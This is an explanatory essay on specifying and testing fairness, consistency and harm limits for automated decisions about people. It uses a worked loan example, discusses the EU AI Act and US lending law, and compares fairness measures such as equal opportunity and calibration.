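# Building and verifying trustworthy AI for regulated decisions about people: fairness, consistency and avoiding harm as engineering requirements

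## Automated decisions about people: the parts of the system and the basic terms

An automated decision system is the whole chain of data, software, rules and people through which an organisation reaches a decision about a person. Banks use such systems to decide whom to lend to, employers to sort job applications, insurers to set premiums and welfare offices to select claims for investigation. The central part is usually a statistical model, which developers fit to past cases to predict something about new ones. Legislators and regulators expect the decisions to be fair and consistent, to do no needless harm and to stay under human control. These expectations are too loose for engineers to build to, so engineers need trustworthiness requirements, which are demands on the system written so that a test can show when the system fails to meet them.

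### One application through the chain

A person applies to a hypothetical lender for a loan. The data are the applicant's completed form and a file the lender gets from a credit bureau. The system first applies a few fixed rules, such as refusing anyone under 18. The application passes these rules and goes to the model, which turns the data into a score, here an estimated 0.68 probability that the applicant will repay. The lender's managers have set the threshold for approval at 0.70, so the system proposes a refusal. If they had set it at 0.65, the same model would have led to an approval for the same person.

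A reviewer then checks the case because it is close to the threshold, and upholds the refusal. The lender sends the applicant a notice with its reasons. If the applicant appeals, perhaps because the credit file is out of date, a second employee decides the case again using corrected data. Throughout, a log records the inputs, the model version, the score, the threshold, the reviewer's action and the text of the notice, so that someone can reconstruct the case a year later.

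The applicant might have a grievance about any of these parts, and a better model would resolve only some of those grievances. In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about nearly every part. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), one of the model's inputs was the "Cohort Default Rate", the average rate of loan defaults at the applicant's school or college, and its use penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The lawyer Mark Metrey (2025), in *No AI Law?*, reports that the office objected to the company's failure to test the effects of using this public figure, not to its use as such.

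Other allegations had little to do with the model. Earnest ran applications through three automated stages, and a "knockout rule" in the first refused everyone who did not have at least a green card (US permanent residence). As the law firm Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* points out, the rule applied before any assessment of the applicant's ability to repay, so the quality of the risk score made no difference for these people. Staff could override the model without written policies, and similar applicants allegedly got different results. The National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI Based Fair Lending Violations* also reports this allegation. The denial notices allegedly gave inaccurate reasons.

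The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office also alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions. If so, the chain was partly a loop, because the habits of earlier reviewers became training data. Earnest neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the parties settled without litigation. The case is therefore better evidence of what a regulator will examine than of what the company did.

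### Where the demands come from

Much of the European vocabulary comes from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by a High-Level Expert Group that the Commission appointed. The group called AI trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. It said little about lawfulness because it assumed that existing legal duties apply anyway. For ethics and robustness, it started from four principles, which Pratesi and Straccia summarise in *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means that organisations are open about what a system does and can, as far as possible, explain its decisions to the people affected.

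From the principles the group derived seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

These are headings more than requirements in an engineer's sense, and in 2020 the group published a self-assessment checklist to make them easier to apply. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) counts the guidelines among the most influential attempts to define trustworthy AI, but adds that there is still no consensus on the definition or on who has the authority to settle it.

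This language has since entered binding law. Under Article 1 of the EU's AI Act, one purpose of the law is the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", together with a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights (European Commission, *Article 1*). Organisations cannot be tested against this statement of purpose; the duties they can breach are in later articles. The strictest duties for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" uses, which include credit scoring and CV-sorting software (European Commission, *AI Act*).

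Similar principles appear outside Europe. Jobin and colleagues coded 84 ethics frameworks from around the world and grouped their contents into 11 principles. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) build on that review in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*. They cite critics who object that such frameworks leave tensions between principles unresolved, such as the tension between transparency and privacy, and give developers no steps to follow. Carroll and colleagues propose starting with what users want, and they asked 829 people in four countries to choose between versions of AI services. The largest cluster, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. In any case, the proposal looks weak for decisions about loans or benefits, because the lender or welfare office chooses the scoring system, not the applicant.

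People who know the principles often cannot apply them. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed developers, users and experts for a late 2025 report and found that many people who work with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce the risks to rights systematically. This is partly because the main terms are vague, so they need plain definitions.

In the City of Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* (2022), **fairness** means not discriminating against people on the basis of protected characteristics, such as age, sex, disability or ethnic origin. The expert group meant something wider, which included the just distribution of benefits and costs. The narrower sense is easier to test.

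**Consistency** means that like cases get like decisions, whichever employee handles them and on whatever day. Jobin and colleagues grouped it under justice and fairness, but a system can have consistency without fairness, or the reverse. Earnest's knockout rule was consistent because it gave everybody without a green card the same answer, yet the complaint was about fairness. Uncontrolled overrides are a consistency problem even where no group is treated worse.

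**Nonmaleficence** is the duty not to harm. For a decision system, it means limiting the harm caused by errors and ordinary operation, whoever suffers it. A lender that wrongly rejects a third of the creditworthy applicants in every group may treat the groups alike and still do a great deal of harm.

**Human-centric design** means building the system around the people it affects and the people who run it. Applicants can learn the reason for a decision and contest it, and reviewers have the authority, information and time to overrule the software. This is useful, but it does not solve the other problems. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) warn in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US standards institute NIST, that human biases are mostly unconscious and that being aware of them does not give people control over them.

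### Three senses of bias, and why "bias-free" is no specification

"Bias" is the most confusing of these terms. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Algorithmic Bias* notes that people use "algorithmic bias" as shorthand for trouble at almost any step, from framing the problem onwards. FRA's *Bias in algorithms* (2022) distinguishes four meanings, one of which is just the name for a constant in a neural network. For decisions about people, it is enough to distinguish three things: statistical error, social stereotype or past injustice, and unlawful discrimination.

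Statistical bias is error that leans in one direction. Unlike random error, it does not balance out on average, as Schwartz and colleagues explain. Suppose the invented lender has few self-employed people in its records, and its model underestimates their chance of repaying by an average of five percentage points. That error is statistical bias even if self-employed people are no more likely than others to belong to a protected group.

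In ordinary speech, a biased decision is a prejudiced one, but social scientists also apply the word to institutions. Schwartz and colleagues use "systemic bias" for procedures that favour some social groups over others. They stress that this can happen without anyone being prejudiced, because it only takes most people following the existing rules. A model can pass on such bias without making any statistical error. If employers have long underpaid members of one group, those people may in fact repay loans less often. A model that predicts this is accurate, but a lender that uses it will refuse some of them loans because of their past low wages.

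Unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion about a practice, and no statistic amounts to it by itself. In EU law, direct discrimination occurs when someone is treated less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a disadvantage, unless the rule is adequately justified. The rough US counterparts are disparate treatment and disparate impact.

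FRA expects algorithms to produce indirect discrimination more often, because permitted inputs can act as proxies for a protected characteristic, as shoe size does for gender and a name does for ethnic origin. It also gives examples of bias without discrimination. A music player may order songs differently for men and women, but it is doubtful that this treats anyone less favourably, and an age limit can be justifiable for a job that demands physical fitness. There is no general threshold at which discrimination begins. A rule that disadvantages 85% or 90% of the users of a particular ethnicity will raise a presumption of discrimination, which the defendant must then rebut. In less clear cases, courts have to weigh the circumstances.

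No supplier can meet a contract term that the system "shall be free of bias", because one of FRA's four meanings of bias is simply differentiation, the tendency that lets a model label round orange objects as oranges and not pears. A credit model without this kind of bias could not tell one applicant from another. *Defining bias in AI-systems* (2025) goes further in its subtitle, "Biased models are fair models".

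Schwartz and colleagues state that zero risk of bias is impossible, so some undesirable bias will remain. A remedy for one kind of bias can also produce another. If the lender raises the scores of an underpaid group to make up for past injustice, it predicts more repayment than its records support, which deliberately introduces statistical bias. The usual measures of fairness also conflict with one another. Even an employer that closes every gap between groups can still wrong an individual. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of "screen out" in US disability law, where a person does badly in an assessment because of a disability and loses the job opportunity.

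*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act requires an examination of "possible biases" that are likely to lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law. This duty relies on the legal sense of bias and does not require systems to be free of all bias. It may even be too narrow, since *It's complicated* (2025) criticises the Act's non-discrimination requirements for concentrating on data and neglecting design choices. One such choice is a threshold, which inspecting the training data would not reveal.

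A limited, numerical claim can replace "bias-free". It specifies the decision, the groups, the error that hurts people, the highest tolerable rate of that error, the measurement period and the consequence of a breach. For example, the invented lender might commit to refusing, in each quarter and in each group, at most 12% of the applicants who would have repaid, and to suspending automatic refusals if it exceeds that figure. A tester would then know what to count, though someone would still have to defend the choice of 12% and of this error over others.

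### Counting the lender's errors

The lender has 10,000 applicants, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B. In group A 80% would repay a loan, and in group B 60% would. These percentages are base rates, the share of each group that truly has the outcome the model predicts. Using its model and threshold, the lender approves 90% of those in each group who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

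In group A, 6,400 people would repay (80% of 8,000), and the lender approves 5,760 of them and refuses 640. Of the 1,600 who would not repay, it approves 320 and refuses 1,280. In group B, 1,200 people would repay and 800 would not. A confusion matrix is a table that compares decisions with the truth in this way.

| | Would repay, approved (true positive) | Would repay, refused (false negative) | Would not repay, approved (false positive) | Would not repay, refused (true negative) |
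|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (8,000) | 5,760 | 640 | 320 | 1,280 |
| Group B (2,000) | 1,080 | 120 | 160 | 640 |
| All (10,000) | 6,840 | 760 | 480 | 1,920 |

"Positive" means the label that the model is built to detect, whether or not that label is favorable. Here it is "will repay". The 760 false negatives are therefore applicants who would have repaid but were refused, and the error harms them. The 480 false positives are borrowers who default, which costs the lender money and harms the borrowers too. In a welfare office that uses a model to detect suspicious claims, a false positive is an honest claimant who is put under investigation. Anyone who quotes an error rate has to say whom the error harms.

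Base rates matter when interpreting such figures. The lender decides correctly in 8,760 cases out of 10,000, or 87.6%, but a lender who approved everybody would be right in 76%. Base rates also affect the error counts within each group. Group A is four times as large as group B, yet it has more than five times as many false negatives (640 against 120) and only twice as many false positives (320 against 160). Because the lender's error rates are the same in both groups, this difference in proportions comes entirely from the different shares of people who would repay.

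A real lender could not fill in the whole table. It would eventually learn that 480 of its 7,320 approved loans went bad, but not how its 2,680 refusals divide into 760 mistakes and 1,920 sound decisions, because people who got no loan had no chance to repay one. For the same reason, it would have to estimate the base rates of 80% and 60%, largely from the records of people whom it or an earlier lender had approved.

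## From legal duty to testable requirement

A lender can turn a legal duty into a test in four steps. It establishes whether the law covers its decision, lists the duties that apply, writes each duty as a requirement, and assembles an assurance case. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the system meets a stated claim. Writing the requirements is the hardest step because the EU's AI Act sets no error rates, so the lender has to set its own.

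### Which decisions the AI Act covers

Suppose the invented lender operates in the EU. Article 6 of the Act (consolidated with this year's amendments by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026) classes a system as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, as credit scoring is, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. An Annex III system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption, so a model that estimates an applicant's chance of repaying cannot be exempt. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before launch and register the system.

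The lender also has to know whether it is a provider, a deployer or both. If it builds the model itself, it is both. If it buys the model, it is normally only the deployer, but under Article 25 it becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a lender changes the purpose in this way if it buys a model for predicting who will answer a mailing and then uses the scores to refuse loans. The original supplier must then hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

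The Act applies to AI systems, and a recital excludes software that only executes rules written by people. The lender's rule refusing everyone under 18 probably falls under this exclusion. Discrimination law still covers such rules, as the dispute over Earnest's knockout rule showed, so the list of duties has to cover every step of the decision, not just the model.

The duties for Annex III systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products. According to the recitals, this was because the standards and the national authorities that are to enforce the rules were not ready on time.

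A system already in use on the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender that launches a system in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years. If it retrains its model every year, it would have to argue that retraining does not significantly change the design. Equal-treatment and data protection law apply to the lender throughout.

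### From articles to components

Articles 9 to 15 contain the technical requirements for high-risk systems. Each corresponds to something that the lender can build or write.

| Article | What the provider must do | Component in the lender's system |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test against criteria set in advance | Risk register, written requirements and test plan |
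| 10, data governance | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data; examine them for bias | Training and test data, with a record of their origin |
| 11, documentation | Show compliance in a technical file before launch and keep it current | Technical file, including the assurance case |
| 12, record-keeping | Enable automatic logging | Decision log |
| 13, instructions | Tell deployers about accuracy, limits and, when appropriate, performance for particular groups | Manual for managers and reviewers |
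| 14, human oversight | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system | Reviewer's screen, override function and stop control |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Declare accuracy, perform consistently, resist faults and attacks | Model, monitoring, fallback procedure and security controls |

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent people who have the authority to act, check that the input data it controls are relevant, monitor the system in use, and keep logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for a lender, which may need a year or more to learn whether a borrower repays and needs the log to connect that outcome to the decision. EU financial services law governs how banks keep these logs. Article 27 also requires a deployer of credit scoring to assess the effect on fundamental rights.

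None of these articles sets a pass mark. Article 9 comes closest, since it requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This stops a lender from testing several models and then choosing the metric on which its preferred model does best. But the same article requires only that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who decides or what level of risk is acceptable.

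This problem remains even with more detailed checklists. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) breaks Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's annex on documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 questions, developed with a bank's developers and compliance staff. One question concerns which outputs the provider treats as signs of risk. The paper suggests automatic alerts as possible evidence, triggered when a fairness measure crosses a safety threshold, but the provider still has to choose the measure and the threshold. The toolkit is for recruitment. It has not yet been evaluated empirically, so nobody yet knows whether firms that answer all 488 questions build better systems.

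Punzi and colleagues also identify duties that a firm may be unable to meet alone. If the lender uses another company's language model to read bank statements, it remains responsible for the finished system, but the Act entitles it to only some of the model documentation that regulators can get. Article 25 requires a written agreement to cover the information and access the lender needs. The EU's AI Office can recommend template terms for such agreements but has not yet published any. The lender should agree with the supplier on the evidence it will need before signing the contract, because it will have little leverage afterwards.

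### Writing a requirement that can fail

*Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a sentence that only looks like a requirement: a loan system must treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". The sentence does not define fair treatment, and "financial background" could include income, employment history or residence, any of which may be a proxy for a protected characteristic. It is also a strange requirement for a lender, which has to consider applicants' finances to lend responsibly.

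They argue that a proper fairness requirement must specify at least four things: which people it protects, which characteristics should not normally distinguish them, which inputs are justified even if their use disadvantages a group, and which notion of fairness applies. These define the requirement, but to test and enforce it, the lender needs a fuller template with six fields: measure, population, threshold, evidence, owner and action on failure.

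The lender begins with "the system shall be fair". Its **measure** of fairness is the share of creditworthy applicants it refuses, which is 10% in both groups.

The **population** must be chosen carefully, because a narrow one can hide the harm. Suppose the lender adds a fixed rule that refuses 200 of the 1,200 creditworthy people in group B before the model scores them. The model approves 90% of the other 1,000, so the rate of wrongful refusal is still 10% among scored applications, but it is 25% (300 out of 1,200) among all applications. The requirement therefore has to cover every completed application, including those that never reach the model.

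The lender sets the **threshold** at the 12% limit mentioned earlier. If the 10,000 applicants are one quarter's intake, it may wrongly refuse at most 768 people in group A and 144 in group B. It now wrongly refuses 640 and 120, which leaves some room for chance variation, but the new fixed rule would put it far over the limit in group B.

A requirement that reads well can still be untestable for lack of **evidence**, because the lender cannot observe whether the people it refused would have repaid. It might grant loans to a random 5% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and see who repays. In group B that means 38 loans a quarter, of which about six would be repaid and 32 would not. The borrowers who default would be harmed, and the lender would learn little. By chance alone, the number repaid could easily be three or nine, which would put the estimated rate of wrongful refusal at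 about 5% or 14%. No one could tell from such a sample whether the lender had kept to 12%.

Credit bureau files are a cheaper source, and they show how refused applicants repaid similar loans from other lenders. These borrowers may not be typical of everyone refused, and some applicants will have found no loan, so the requirement has to state in advance how the tester will treat the missing cases. The lender also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, and Article 4a of the amended Act sets conditions for using sensitive data to find out.

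The **owner** should be a role with the power to stop the system, preferably outside the team that built the model. The **action on failure** should be something an observer could see happen. "Management will review the matter" does not qualify, because a review may change nothing.

The lender's requirement now reads:

- Measure: the share of applicants who would have repaid but whom the lender refuses.
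- Population: all completed personal-loan applications in a calendar quarter, counted separately for groups A and B.
- Threshold: at most 12% in each group.
- Evidence: repayment after 12 months, from the lender's own records for approved applicants and from bureau files for refused ones, with a fixed rule for missing cases.
- Owner: the head of credit risk.
- Action on failure: automatic refusals stop within five working days, and staff decide those cases until a corrected system passes.

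A test can show that a model fails this requirement, but a bad model could refuse people for a year before the first results arrived. The lender therefore adds a release requirement that each new model meet the same threshold on the same measure, using past applications, before anyone uses it. Past applications have the same gap in their records, so this test gives an early warning but does not replace the later one.

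Duties about process fit the same template. Article 14 includes a duty to let people interrupt the system. The lender might turn this into a requirement that the duty manager can halt all automatic refusals within ten minutes, with an unannounced drill each quarter as evidence. The population is then the drills, and one failed drill is a breach.

### A proposal to automate the drafting

Ramadan and colleagues want software to help with this drafting, because the knowledge it requires is scattered across statutes, guidance and experts. They propose two linked knowledge graphs, which are machine-readable networks of concepts and the relations between them. One would hold general knowledge about fairness and the law, and the other knowledge about a field such as lending. A tool called FairReq would use the graphs to help an engineer fill in a sentence template, and another, FairCheck, would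 compare the resulting requirement with the system's design and code.

In the paper's example, a loan system sends applicants with an income above 5,000 to one model and everybody else to another. If the graph records that income is a proxy for age, the tool would flag the branch before anyone trains either model. The same method might reveal when information about a protected characteristic passes from one component to another. For instance, banks may lawfully use nationality to assess money-laundering risk, but if the resulting score feeds the credit model, nationality can influence the loan decision too.

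This is a research plan and neither tool has been built, so there is no evidence that engineers would write better requirements with them or that the checks would find real faults. The design check treats the model as a black box and examines the data flows around it, so it could catch a suspicious branch but not establish that the lender refuses at most 12% of creditworthy applicants. People would still have to make the hardest judgement. Income, for example, is related to age but also relevant to repayment, and somebody has to enter in the graph whether using it is justified.

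### The assurance case

Safety engineers developed assurance cases for hazardous systems such as railways and nuclear plants, where a passed test proves little unless somebody also shows that it was the right test. For the lender, the top claim might be that its personal-loan system kept within the 12% limit in both groups in the first quarter of 2028. Alongside the test result, four supporting claims need evidence:

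- The limit addresses a harm that matters. The evidence is the board's recorded decision, with the alternatives it rejected.
- The outcome data represent the people who applied. The evidence is a comparison between applicants whose repayment is known and all applicants that quarter.
- The lender tested the decisions it actually made. The evidence is a match between the test file and the decision log, including the model version.
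- A breach would lead to action. The evidence is a rehearsal in which staff feed the monitoring software a quarter of deliberately faulty decisions.

If the test file leaves out the applications that the fixed rules refused, the top claim fails, however good the measured rate. Unlike a folder of test reports, the argument shows which conclusions depend on which evidence. It should also include its own weak points. The second claim is the weakest here, because the lender knows least about the people it refused. Punzi and colleagues' questions would help the lender gather evidence article by article, but someone would still have to connect the answers into an argument.

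The AI Act requires providers to produce technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and to keep it for ten years. An assurance case is a sensible way to organise this documentation, although the Act does not use the term. For most Annex III uses, including credit scoring, Article 43 prescribes internal control. The provider assesses itself, and does so again after any substantial modification, without a notified body (the Act's name for an officially designated outside assessor). Nobody outside the company has to read the assurance case before launch, although authorities can demand the documents if they choose to.

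### What the standards supply

Under Article 40, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform to the requirements of the Act that the standard covers, once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. An authority then starts by assuming that the system meets those requirements, so the provider does not have to prove it from scratch. The presumption is not a defence to a claim under discrimination law, which is separate.

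As of early December 2026, one standard has reached this stage. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert records that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July and that the Official Journal published its reference on 14 October. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard specifies a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. A quality management system is the set of policies and procedures a company uses to control its own work, and Article 17 makes one compulsory. According to the British standards body BSI (2026), the older general standards for quality and AI management, ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, were not enough because neither covers the reporting of serious incidents or communication with authorities as the Act requires.

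This does little to support the lender's fairness claim, because a company can follow excellent procedures and still produce a model that refuses too many creditworthy people. Even the legal benefit is slightly unclear. Article 40 attaches the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The 2026 amendment refers to a presumption for both sections, so its drafters evidently assumed that it covers Section 3 too. Banks need the presumption less, because complying with EU rules on their internal governance satisfies most of Article 17.

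The standards that matter more for fairness are unfinished. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and bias among the standards still under development. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, gives November 2026 as the date of the English version of the draft bias standard, prEN 18283. The standard will define concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, including bias that comes from an algorithm's design rather than from data. Its scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If the final text keeps this wording, a company will still need to state in its specification which bias it does not want.

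The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, takes the same approach. According to the summary in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), it requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. A lender will therefore probably not learn from a standard whether 12% is acceptable. DIN held a public enquiry on the draft from 11 September to 11 November 2026. Even after publication, a standard must pass a review of its compatibility with the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which the Commission carries out.

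### The same lender in the United States

US law gives no single answer on whether the lender must test for group disparities. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and for nearly 50 years regulators held that this included disparate impact. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removed this doctrine, which it calls the "effects test", effective 21 July (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The bureau adopted the rule as proposed despite roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed (Husch Blackwell, 2026).

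Enforcement had changed even earlier. In its spring report to Congress, cited in Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau said it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Applicants can also sue under the act themselves, and according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's interpretation of the statute in the new rule.

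Other laws still allow disparate impact claims. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages, allows them, and a rule about the credit act does not change that. Several states also have their own laws, and Leung (2026), a compliance blogger, names California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York. The Earnest settlement shows that the Massachusetts attorney general will pursue a lender over the effects of a single input.

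Two states also have new rules on automated decisions that apply from 1 January 2027. Colorado's 2024 act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, but SB 26-189 replaced it before it took effect. A company that built its specification around the 2024 duty has to derive its requirements again from the new act, because that duty may not have survived.

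Rules from California's privacy agency apply when a business uses software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. They mainly cover notice, opting out and access to information, and set no limit on disparities between groups. California's privacy law also exempts personal data covered by the federal financial privacy act, so the rules may not apply to much of a lender's file.

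The lender's specification therefore depends on its location and its product:

| Where and what it lends | Legal position on group disparities | Effect on the specification |
|---|---|---|
| EU, personal loans | Indirect discrimination is unlawful unless justified; Articles 9 and 10 also apply from 2 December 2027 | Measure and threshold fixed before testing; written justification for any remaining gap |
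| US, personal loans, federal law | The CFPB no longer pursues disparate impact; intentional discrimination remains unlawful | The 12% limit becomes company policy; tests for forbidden inputs and unequal treatment by staff remain necessary |
| US, mortgages | The Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims | The limit stays, and the lender also searches for less discriminatory alternatives |
| Massachusetts, personal loans | The attorney general has pursued disparate impact | The limit stays, with separate tests of single inputs and fixed rules |

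The measure may have to change as well. A disparate impact claim usually starts from approval rates, and the lender approves 76% of group A (6,080 of 8,000) but 62% of group B (1,240 of 2,000). Although it meets its 12% limit in both groups, it still has to explain the gap of 14 percentage points. The lender would point to the difference in base rates, and the claimant might answer that another model could predict repayment equally well with a smaller gap. A lender that works in several of these places could write one specification to the strictest standard. This is simpler to run, but the specification should still record which parts the law requires and which are the lender's own policy, because a later manager may drop a policy without asking the lawyers.

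### Who should choose the number

One objection is that the 12% limit is a political choice that engineers have no mandate to make, because it determines how many creditworthy people the lender may refuse in order to limit its defaults. Lowering the limit to 8% would reduce the maximum number of wrongful refusals each quarter by 304, to 512 in group A and 96 in group B, but would probably lead to more loans that go bad. Engineers can estimate both effects statistically, but the estimates don't determine which limit is better.

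The usual reply is that someone makes the choice even if nobody writes it down. The lender's managers made it when they set the approval threshold at 0.70. That threshold led to a certain number of wrongful refusals, and nobody had to defend the number because no document recorded it. A written requirement states a figure and names who is responsible for the choice, so a board, regulator or court can dispute it.

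This reply is right about engineers but too optimistic about exposure. Under the AI Act, authorities can obtain the technical file on request but applicants cannot, and providers of credit scoring assess their own compliance. A threshold that only the lender's own staff read exposes very little. The draft risk standard would let the provider set the acceptable level of risk, and here the provider is a private company with an interest in the answer. A welfare office is better placed because its elected council can debate the figure and vote on it.

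Engineers can still calculate how much of a burden each possible limit would impose and on whom, and they can decline to build to a requirement that says only "fair" until someone with authority has chosen a limit. They should also warn that a limit tends to become a target. The lender now wrongly refuses 10%, and under a 12% limit its managers could let that drift to 11.9% without a breach. A second requirement, limiting how much worse a new model may do than the one it replaces, would make the drift visible, though someone would have to choose that margin too.

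## Choosing a measure of fairness

The lender's 12% limit applies to the share of creditworthy applicants it refuses. The lender could instead have compared the groups' approval rates or the share of their loans that go bad. Its system's results are equal across the groups on some of these measures and unequal on others. A better threshold will not fix this, because some of these measures cannot be equal at the same time when the groups' base rates differ.

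### The measures and the lender's results

In the formulas below, Y is 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not, D is 1 if the lender approves the loan and 0 if it refuses, and S is the model's score. For example, P(D = 1 given Y = 1) is the share approved among applicants who would repay. The lender calculates each quantity separately for each group, and the measure is satisfied if the results match across groups.

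| Measure | Quantity to compare | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates (demographic parity) | P(D = 1) | 76% | 62% |
| Equal opportunity | P(D = 1 given Y = 1) | 90% | 90% |
| Equal error rates (equalised odds) | P(D = 0 given Y = 1) and P(D = 1 given Y = 0) | 10% and 20% | 10% and 20% |
| Equal precision (predictive parity) | P(Y = 1 given D = 1) | 94.7% | 87.1% |
| Calibration | P(Y = 1 given S = s), which should equal s for every score s | depends on the scores | depends on the scores |

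**Equal selection rates** protect a group's share of a benefit, regardless of its members' records. They suit decisions with no trustworthy outcome to predict, or where giving the benefit to the wrong person does little harm, such as choosing who sees a job advertisement. They are expensive in lending. Raising group B's approval rate to 76% to match group A's would mean 1,520 loans, but only 1,200 people in group B would repay. At least 320 would default, twice as many as now, even if the model could identify every good borrower. Cutting group A's approval rate to 62% instead would deny loans to at least 1,440 of its 6,400 creditworthy people (22.5%) without giving group B any more loans.

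**Equal opportunity** protects people who merit the good outcome. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends it for hiring and admissions, where the harmful error is to reject a qualified candidate. For firing and risk assessment, it recommends equal false positive rates, because the harmful error is to flag an innocent person. Choosing the wrong measure can hide the harm completely. For example, an employer that compared only false positive rates in hiring could reject any number of qualified people from one group without changing the result.

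**Equal error rates** combine both comparisons, which makes sense when both errors hurt the person. Loans are an example, because a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than one who was refused.

An error rate can fall without any reduction in errors if its denominator grows. Suppose the lender advertises to very safe borrowers in group B, and 800 of them apply and get loans. The group's wrongful refusal rate falls from 10% (120 of 1,200) to 6% (120 of 2,000), although the lender still refuses the same 120 people. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes the same effect in decisions about detaining criminal defendants. It also shows that worse predictions can sometimes lower a group's false positive rate. Courts could then equalize the rates by detaining Black defendants who are "simply unlucky" rather than the riskiest.

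**Equal precision** means positive decisions are correct equally often in each group. At the lender, 5.3% of approved borrowers in group A default, compared with 12.9% in group B, so group B's borrowers more often get loans they cannot repay. In welfare screening, where a positive decision starts an investigation, lower precision in one group means the office investigates that group's members on weaker grounds.

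To match group A's precision while still approving 90% of group B's repayers, the lender would have to reduce the share of group B's non-repayers it approves from 20% to 7.5%, or from 160 people to 60. A stricter threshold would also exclude some repayers, so the lender would need better information about group B. Even then, group B's approval rate would fall from 62% to 57%, widening the gap in approval rates between the groups.

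**Calibration** means that scores match actual repayment rates in every group. Of applicants with a score of 0.68, for example, 68% repay in each group. Calibration matters most when people act on the score itself, such as when a reviewer decides a borderline case or a lender sets interest rates by risk. Calibration alone is a weak safeguard. If 80% of group A and 60% of group B repay, a model that gives everyone in group A a score of 0.80 and everyone in group B a score of 0.60 is perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.70, the lender would approve all of group A and refuse all of group B, including 1,200 people who would repay.

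### Why the measures conflict

The conflict became well known in 2016 through a public dispute over COMPAS, a system that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. As Ramadan and colleagues recount, journalists at ProPublica showed that COMPAS violated equality of error rates, and its developer, Northpointe, replied that it satisfied predictive parity. Alexandra Chouldechova explained in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that both could be right.

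The explanation needs only the confusion matrix. Let p be a group's base rate, FNR its false negative rate, FPR its false positive rate and PPV its precision (short for "positive predictive value"). In a group of N people:

- true positives = N × p × (1 − FNR)
- false positives = N × (1 − p) × FPR

Precision is the share of true positives among all positive decisions. The ratio of false to true positives is therefore (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting this equal to the ratio of the two lines above and solving for FPR gives Chouldechova's identity:

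FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

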